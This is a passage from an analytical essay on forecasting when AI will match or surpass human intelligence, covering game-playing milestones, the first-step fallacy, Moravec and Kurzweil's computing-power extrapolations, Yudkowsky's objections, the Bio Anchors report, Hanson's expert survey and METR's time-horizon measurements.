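| Recognising objects in photographs (the ImageNet test) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Most of these endpoints are debatable. AI Impacts ends the chess figure in 2006, when a program's rating passed the best human rating, because Deep Blue's narrow win over six games doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. Counting to that win, in 1997, would give 40 years. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so Chinook never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses for early Go programs, because they rarely played in tournaments. The StarCraft comparison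 depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than a person can (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

The range from 3 to 49 years is too wide to predict how long general intelligence would take to cross the human range. The sample is also small and selective. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to measure more of these times and found that for some tasks people had tested machines only against experts, which leaves no starting point for the measurement.

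These figures also call for care because a slow climb through the human range in chess need not mean a slow climb today. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, going from a beginner's 800 to the human record of 2,882 takes 8.6 tenfold increases. Chess programs took decades to gain that much computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, 8.6 tenfold increases take 14 years. This isn't a forecast, because training a system is not the same as running a chess program.

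### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell notes that people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. She considers this a mistake because it assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any success with a narrow tool moves the field closer to AGI.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had named this the first-step fallacy. He worked on machine translation in the 1950s, when researchers solved so many problems in the first year that they thought they would soon have a working system. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that the solved problems were "just the simplest ones" and that the few remaining ones were very hard. US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years without getting a good system.

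Suppose a project has 100 problems to solve and the team solves 80 in the first year. If we forecast from that pace, we would expect the other 20 to take three months. But if each of them takes a year and the team has to solve them one at a time, the project will need another 20 years.

Dreyfus later said AI researchers believed they had been "inching along a continuum" ever since their first programs, so any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. He quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. For Dreyfus, the unexpected obstacle was common sense, and Mitchell agrees. People understand without being told that a guest who says "it's cold in here" may want someone to close the window, and nobody knew how to program this kind of understanding.

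The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is misleading because we already know that trees don't reach the moon. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. Rockets based on the same principle reached the moon 33 years later. Height alone was a poor measure of progress because it didn't show whether people could keep going with the same method.

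That seems a better test for AI as well. Deep Blue fails it, because making it a hundred times faster would only have improved its chess. The mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s fail it too. Language models now translate fluently, but their developers achieved this by training them on huge amounts of text, not by adding to those dictionaries.

### Methods that became more general

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does better on this test. In 2017 its developers gave it the rules of chess and no human games to learn from. It played against itself, searching ahead with the help of a neural network that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. After each round of games, training adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves the search had favored and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network was then used in the next games.

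AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's rate twenty years earlier, but its network was much better at choosing which moves to examine. AlphaZero also used the same learning method to master Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025) takes AlphaZero as a sign that AGI may be closer than most people believe, because it taught itself more about chess in four hours than people had discovered in 1,500 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since AlphaZero had thousands of specialised chips and could play millions of games in an afternoon. It could practise this way only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, whereas nobody can simulate marriage counselling to see which advice works.

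AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go, so each trained system was still a narrow tool. The method for making them had become more general, which was real progress over Deep Blue, but it applied only to games with exact rules and a clear result.

Language models went further, because one trained system can do many different tasks. Shah and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The same model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, did as well as the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad, and beat people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science.

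In 2021 Mitchell listed OpenAI's GPT-3 alongside Deep Blue as a system that people had called a step towards general intelligence. With hindsight, the description fits GPT-3 much better than Deep Blue. Later language models kept GPT-3's basic method of learning from large amounts of text, added further training, and could do many things it could not. Mitchell was right that success on one task doesn't by itself show that a system is a step towards general intelligence, and for GPT-3 the evidence came from what later models did with the same method.

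This weakens the first-step objection to language models, but it doesn't measure how far they are from superintelligence. A method that works on a hundred new tasks can still fail on the next one, and nobody knows how many tasks remain.

### What chess proves about superhuman ability

Shah and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use chess and Go in a more careful argument. They want to show that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people, an assumption they call "no human ceiling". They make three claims:

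- **Machines are already superhuman at some tasks.** The best chess program had a rating of 3,643 in 2024, against a human record of 2,882. By the Elo formula, it should score 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. They add Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and mention in passing that computers have long been better than people at arithmetic.
- **AI systems are becoming more general.** They expect superhuman ability to spread to more and more tasks as a result.
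- **There is no known reason why AI should stop at human level.** They looked for a principled argument that it would and didn't find one, though they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal".

The first claim is hard to dispute. Chess is better evidence against a human ceiling than arithmetic is, because nobody had a complete set of instructions for playing well. AlphaZero is particularly good evidence, since it surpassed human players without copying them.

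But people may be unusually easy to surpass at chess. The rules determine who won, so a program can discover that a strange move works even if every grandmaster dislikes it. A system that learns to write condolence letters from people's ratings has no independent check like this, and could stop improving once it matches what its raters prefer. The argument therefore works best for tasks whose results a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. For wisdom and social skill, which Bostrom's definition also covers, it depends much more on the second and third claims.

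None of this supports a date, because the program's lead of 761 points over the best human would be the same whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2130. Shah and colleagues treat timelines as a separate assumption, call them highly uncertain, and list forecasts based on computing power, surveys and past cases. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but they define this as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave superintelligence for later research.

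Stafford goes further in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describing chess as a domain where superhuman intelligence has existed for decades. That is true of chess, as it is of arithmetic, but it dates only the arrival of superhuman chess, around 1997 or 2006 depending on the test.

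## Extrapolating computing power from adding machines to brains

Chess forecasters had a number that tracked progress only at chess. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil wanted one that would work for intelligence as a whole. Both chose price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. They plotted it from the mechanical calculators and tabulating machines of the early 1900s to the computers of their own day, then extended the line to find the year when $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs. Their forecasts therefore use the history of calculators directly, as early data points on the graph.

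### Rating a brain in calculations per second

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls disagreeing with John McCarthy, his adviser in the 1970s. McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to find. Moravec was trying to make a robot see. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says that fully matching the views from two eyes took the computer hours, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. He decided that AI needed about a million times more computing power.

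Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
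3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Scaling up by size is the weak part, because it assumes that the brain tissue we use to plan a holiday does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the tissue that detects edges. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec had instead scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³.

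Moravec thought chess supported the newer figure. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

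Kurzweil counted connections instead. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes the brain as having a hundred trillion connections that all compute at once, and puts the total at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, or 200 for each connection. He often rounded the total to 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Part of the gap arises because Moravec was estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to get the same results as a large group of neurons. He accepted that his figure was probably too low to simulate the neurons themselves.

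Both estimates assign the brain a single amount of computing power, whatever it is doing. That is awkward because Moravec rated a person doing general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second, compared with 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. If he had based his conversion on arithmetic, he would have concluded that adding machines overtook the brain before he was born. He had a good reason to use vision instead, because evolution has had a very long time to make it efficient. But nobody knows the conversion rate for judging someone's character or settling a quarrel, which are closer to what people mean by general intelligence.

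### From a curve to a year

Once a forecaster has a figure for the brain, the rest is a short calculation:

arrival year = start year + doubling time × log₂(brain capacity ÷ current capacity)

Suppose an affordable computer in 1998 does 10⁹ operations a second, the brain does 10¹⁴, and computers double in power every 18 months. The brain is then 100,000 times as powerful, so computers need log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, doublings to match it. These take 25 years, which gives a date of 2023. If the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, computers need another 6.6 doublings, which moves the date ten years, to 2033.

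The method's main attraction is that an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by only a decade. Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they apply to every doubling.

Those inputs are rounder than Moravec's. He put the computers available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 million instructions a second. His later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* rates the personal computers of 1999 as a million times too weak to match a brain, or about 10⁸ instructions a second. He also thought that computing power had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and was now doubling every year.

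| Start | Capacity then | Brain | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2023 |
| 1998 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 18 months | 2033 |
| 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2016 |
| 1999 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2019 |
| 1999 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2029 |
| 1999 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 12 months | 2026 |

Moravec predicted in print that home computers would reach the brain's level "before 2030", which leaves some slack if the yearly doubling continued. Kurzweil's forecast left less slack. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, projects that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023, three years before the date in the last row of the table.

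He could expect this because he thought the doubling time was shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he gives it as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time of writing. Kurzweil (2001) had already presented this acceleration as a general law of technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The old calculators matter to his forecast because, without the slow early doublings, there would be much less acceleration to extrapolate.

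### What the adding machines add to the curve

The economist William Nordhaus built the most careful version of this curve in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared each with a person using pencil and paper. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. On this scale, a computer that runs a million instructions a second has the computing power of about 150 million such people.

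Early calculating machines were not very far ahead of people. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add a long list by hand could do it in a minute and a half with its calculator. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests.

Between 1850 and 2006, Nordhaus found,

- computing speed rose about 2 trillion times,
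- the price of a calculation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion,
- and its price relative to wages fell by a factor of about 73 trillion.

Very little of this happened in the age of adding machines. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person, which accounts for only four of the 41 doublings in the whole series. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it could also have come in a neighbouring year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, followed by growth of 55% a year.

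A forecaster in 1939 with data only from the mechanical era, plus Moravec's later figure for the brain, would have predicted that machines would match the brain's computing power in about 3370. Typical speed grew 2.4% a year between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939, so it doubled about every 29 years, and the brain was 50 doublings away. Price fell only 1.1% a year, and extrapolating from that gives a date later than 5000.

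The same forecaster does much better with Moravec's own numbers, which have calculation improving a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, or doubling every four years. That rate leads to about 2115. The dates from these two studies of the same adding machines differ by more than a thousand years, even though the studies are not fully independent. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), much of the data in Nordhaus's earlier version came from Moravec. Nordhaus later added historical records for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and he warns of large errors in everything before 1945.

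On either set of numbers, our forecaster's date is about a century or more too late, because the price of adding machines gave no sign of the vacuum tube. This also casts doubt on Kurzweil's smooth acceleration. If most of the bend comes from one change of technology in the 1940s, there is less reason to expect the curve to keep bending. Nordhaus did find a second acceleration from about 1985, which gives Kurzweil some support, but progress later slowed. AI Impacts found that a tenfold gain per dollar took roughly four years on average over the 25 years before 2015, but would take 10 to 16 years at the pace of the last six to eight of those years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also count newer kinds of chips and cloud computing, and date the slowdown to the mid-2010s.

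### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

| Forecast | Hardware | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ a second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Humanlike performance in personal computers in about forty years, or 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ a second in home computers before 2030 | Humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in about forty years, or 2038 |
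| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ a second for $1,000 around 2023 | Human level by 2029, the singularity in 2045 |

Moravec had given an even earlier date in 1978, when he argued in a science fiction magazine that a crash programme could connect millions of microprocessors and reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years. Nobody paid for such a programme, and the wait in his forecasts later grew from ten years to forty. Over the same period, the price he assumed for a machine fell from billions of dollars to $1,000. By 1998 he thought people would not tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

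Later writers often give Moravec's 1988 prediction as AI in 2010. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does so, and says he later moved the date to 2040. It also says Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted AI for the late 2020s. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay, uses the 2010 date too. In comments on that essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes the sentence from Moravec's 1988 book that seems to be the source of the date. The sentence is about when the hardware would be available. Christiano thinks Moravec expected the big effects of AI at some point between 2010 and 2030. That reading seems fairer, and it matters for the score because it gives Moravec a few more years to be proved right, whereas a prediction of AI in 2010 failed long ago.

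*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". His 2045 date uses the same curve with a higher threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. If one brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, ten billion brains do 10²⁶, and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. To get from 10¹⁶ in 2023 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double every eight months. With yearly doubling, it would take until 2056.

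Bostrom applied the method to superintelligence directly in the late 1990s, and argued that it could arrive within the first third of this century.

### The score in late 2026

The hardware forecasts did well, especially Moravec's. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, six years before his deadline and below his price. HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation* gives a price of three cents for a billion calculations a second in late 2017. At that price, $1,000 buys 3 × 10¹³, so the half of his 1988 forecast about $1,000 computers came true more than a decade early. His 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ is only about three times higher. Even if the price has since fallen at a rate of just tenfold every 16 years, the slow end of AI Impacts' range, $1,000 would now buy slightly more than that.

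Moravec thought a computer matching the brain would also need about 100 terabytes of memory, based on the rule that a computer needs one byte for each instruction it runs per second. A $1,000 computer in 2026 has thousands of times less working memory.

Computing hardware is behind Kurzweil's schedule. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 forecast, projects that AI hardware will become 35 to 60% more cost-effective each year. Starting from the 2017 price, even the faster rate gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second for $1,000 in late 2026, less than a quarter of the 10¹⁶ he expected by 2023. At these rates, hardware would reach 10¹⁶ between 2030 and 2037. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything* lists earlier dates that also proved wrong, with 10¹⁶ in 2020 and computers able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025.

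The forecasts about intelligence are harder to score, mainly because the important deadlines have not passed. Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute version in 2025. No system can yet do everything that any human can do, but the 2029 deadline is still three years away. Moravec correctly expected home vacuum robots by 2005, but his forecast of versatile "universal" robots by 2010 was much too early. He pictured machine progress as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination both among the highest peaks. Machines have since become good at conversation but are still clumsy in a kitchen, so progress on those two abilities has been less even than his picture implied.

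Intelligence did not arrive when the hardware did. In 2004 a supercomputer passed Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had a program that could use it to think. Intelligence has not arrived on $1,000 computers either, since the leading AI systems run in data centres.

Learning is a large part of the reason. GPT-3's training took about 10²³ operations, which would take 32 years on a machine running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a computer powerful enough to run a mind is still far from powerful enough to create one. Moravec anticipated this. He expected factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside robots, to do the learning and copy the results to the robots. Such a computer could have trained GPT-3 in twelve days, but GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken it six years.

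Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had made so little progress. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines and stayed at about a million instructions a second, barely enough to match an insect. If he is right, those thirty years are weak evidence of how hard AI is, and a sceptic should not count each one as a full failed attempt. His best evidence was chess, where companies lent programmers their biggest computers and progress was steady throughout.

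### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks none of this can produce a date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with an imaginary Moravec in 1988 that the arrival of AGI depends on three things. Forecasters can plot the first, how much computing power is available. They have no good graph of the second, how fast people are learning to build minds, and they know almost nothing about the third, how much computing power AGI needs at each level of that knowledge. In his view, ignorance of even one of these is enough to ruin the forecast.

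Yudkowsky compares computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that predicting AGI from computing power seems more sensible only because we understand that difference less.

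The imaginary Moravec replies that even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that the error could go either way, so AI in 2000 would be as reasonable a forecast as AI in 2020. He doesn't think the computing power needed for AI has to be anywhere near the brain's. The amount needed also keeps falling as people learn more, and we can't work out how quickly by studying the brain.

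More generally, Yudkowsky thinks forecasters almost never time a new invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. People foresaw nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He is willing to predict that AGI will come eventually. But he gives only a couple of examples to support the two-year rule, and forecasters did much better with chess, where they could measure how far programs still had to go.

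Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI forecasting, gave the most important reply in the comments on the essay. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI has grown by only a few. More computing power improves AI directly and also helps researchers run more experiments and find methods that work at large scale. Shulman concludes that a forecast should use computing power, labour and time together, but give computing power the most weight because it has changed the most.

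This is a good answer to the energy comparison. More computation has accompanied better AI for decades, while extra energy has made programs smarter only by powering more computation.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that ideas must matter too, since an ELIZA-style chatbot obviously couldn't compete with GPT-3 at any size. To reconcile the two views, Mark Xu suggested that every method improves with more computing power up to some point and then stalls, and that a new method mostly lets the improvement continue. Christiano's experiments with chess programs fit this. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But the old software could not reach 2015's standard on any realistic amount of hardware.

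More recent research tends to support Shulman's view. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more at larger scales. Progress that seems to come from clever ideas may therefore depend on bigger computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious, noting that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten and that much of the gain may come from better data.

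There is a strong case for watching computing power to judge whether AI will keep improving. Yudkowsky's other question is still open, because Shulman doesn't say how much computing power is enough.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. It estimates when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will become affordable. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

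Cotra changed Moravec's method by estimating the computation needed to train an AI instead of the computation needed to run one. She also counted better algorithms as extra computation, so her curve tracks "effective compute", the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

She set the threshold at a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One was the computation a brain does over a lifetime of learning. Others assumed an artificial network about as capable as a brain, and differed in how far ahead it has to plan, from seconds to years. The largest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes.

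In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) thinks a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, but that Cotra's report got most of the difficult parts right, including the growth in spending and the falling price of computation. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure has been about 200%. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Alexander says her model implied.

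Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance by roughly 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it by roughly 2032, ten years earlier.

Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then lowered that rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Her concern was sensible, but later work instead found faster gains on harder tasks where more remained to discover. Cotra said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

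*Takeoff speeds update* had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier about Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The update puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. That change and a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate move the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030.

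Alexander finds this encouraging because, with one number corrected, the model gives roughly the date many forecasters now expect. He also points out that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected to invalidate the calculation has not appeared.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, arguing that rough estimates work when each guess is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when the forecaster has no idea what the right quantity is. It treats the nematodes as a warning sign that was missed, since what an individual worm computes has no bearing on how people evolved. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out and leave a reasonable one in the middle. The paper compares this to an economist's growth forecast that allows for both the Second Coming and a visit from generous aliens, which would be a reason to doubt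 the rest of the forecast even if the two cancelled.

It also argues that the calculation has changed since 2024 because developers have improved AI by letting it compute for longer before it answers. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One reader replied that computing for longer soon becomes too expensive to alter the long-run trend.

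The rebuttal declares Yudkowsky the winner because he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. That seems premature, since neither AGI nor transformative AI in Cotra's sense has arrived. Both sides are comparing her model with current opinion, and a corrected model that agrees with current opinion has not yet passed a test. The retrospectives do show that the formula can tolerate only some errors in its inputs. Cotra's biological guesses ranged over many orders of magnitude, but they distorted the forecast less than the error in one growth rate did, because the model applies that rate again every year.

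Forecasters have since begun to set the threshold without relying on the brain's computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that still counts effective compute but derives its threshold from AI time horizons on coding tasks.

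## Measuring the distance left to human-level AI

Computing power is only an input to AI, so a forecaster who plots it still has to guess how much human-level AI requires. Others have tried to measure ability directly. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, asked experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

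### Hanson's survey

In 2012 Hanson went to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier. A program that wrote sentences about short videos impressed him most, although human judges rated only 27% of its sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that work in this area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

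Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at talks and workshops the same question. These are most of the answers he published.

| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | |
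| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Solving constraint problems | Already past human level | |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Reasoning about constraints | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large data sets | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
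| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | |

If a field covers p per cent of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time left is

20 × (100 − p) / p years

At 10% that is 180 years, and at 5% it is 380. Hanson concluded that we probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

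The sample is small and consists of people Hanson happened to meet. But he sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that respondents couldn't look back and pick whichever area had done well.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same arithmetic to a larger survey from 2016. The combined answers give a date of 2056 for human-level AI, but the answers from people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield give 2162. Perhaps people with less experience had seen only the years of fast progress.

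### Why the centuries now look doubtful

The assumption of a steady pace was already doubtful while Hanson was collecting answers. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) found that only one respondent had noticed any acceleration. Three of the people who answered in 2015 and 2016 had noticed some, and all three said it had happened in the previous few years, soon after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

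Respondents may also have described growth misleadingly. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some of them expected steady exponential growth but did not think of it as acceleration. A field that is at 10% and doubles its progress every five years needs 17 more years to reach 100%, rather than the 180 in the straight-line forecast.

Subfields also did not advance separately. AI Impacts suggests that researchers expected a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills, and language models have partly done this. At the pace Kautz described in 2016, language would now be about 15% of the way to human level, which is hard to believe when people mistake these systems for humans in conversation.

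The percentages are also hard to interpret. Husfeldt's answer implies nearly 4,000 more years of work on explanation. Language models made that estimate obsolete within a few years if he meant explaining a subject to a person, but much less has changed if he meant explaining why a program reached its answer. Faltings's field, which covers problems such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, had passed human level before the twenty years began. So had arithmetic, and neither led to similar progress in the other fields. Treating any of these percentages as a measured fraction of the distance to a general mind risks the first-step fallacy.

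Hanson may still be right about some of the remaining distance. If human level means human level at everything, the date depends on the slowest subfield, and robots are still clumsy with their hands. The survey is a poor guide to when AI will match people at most mental tasks, but it was a fair warning that progress in one field need not bring progress in another.

### How METR measures a time horizon

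METR replaced the expert's impression with a stopwatch. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ran from picking out a certain type of file, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours, and a few were longer still.
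2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock. METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks researchers had to estimate the length.
3. Each AI tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
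4. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success at any task length.
5. It plots the length at which the chance is 50% against the AI's release date, and works out how long the leading systems take to double it.

The curve in the fourth step has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI to match its results as closely as possible. A larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon.

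The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so it could be expected to succeed four times out of five only on tasks of up to roughly 20 minutes.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work by itself. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

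### From two seconds to a working week

| AI system | Reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (released in 2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

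Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend, they expected the horizon to reach one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress since then has been faster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

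By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a month of work is two more doublings away. At this pace AI would get there in the summer of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in the original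 range. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the measurement again relies partly on expert impressions.

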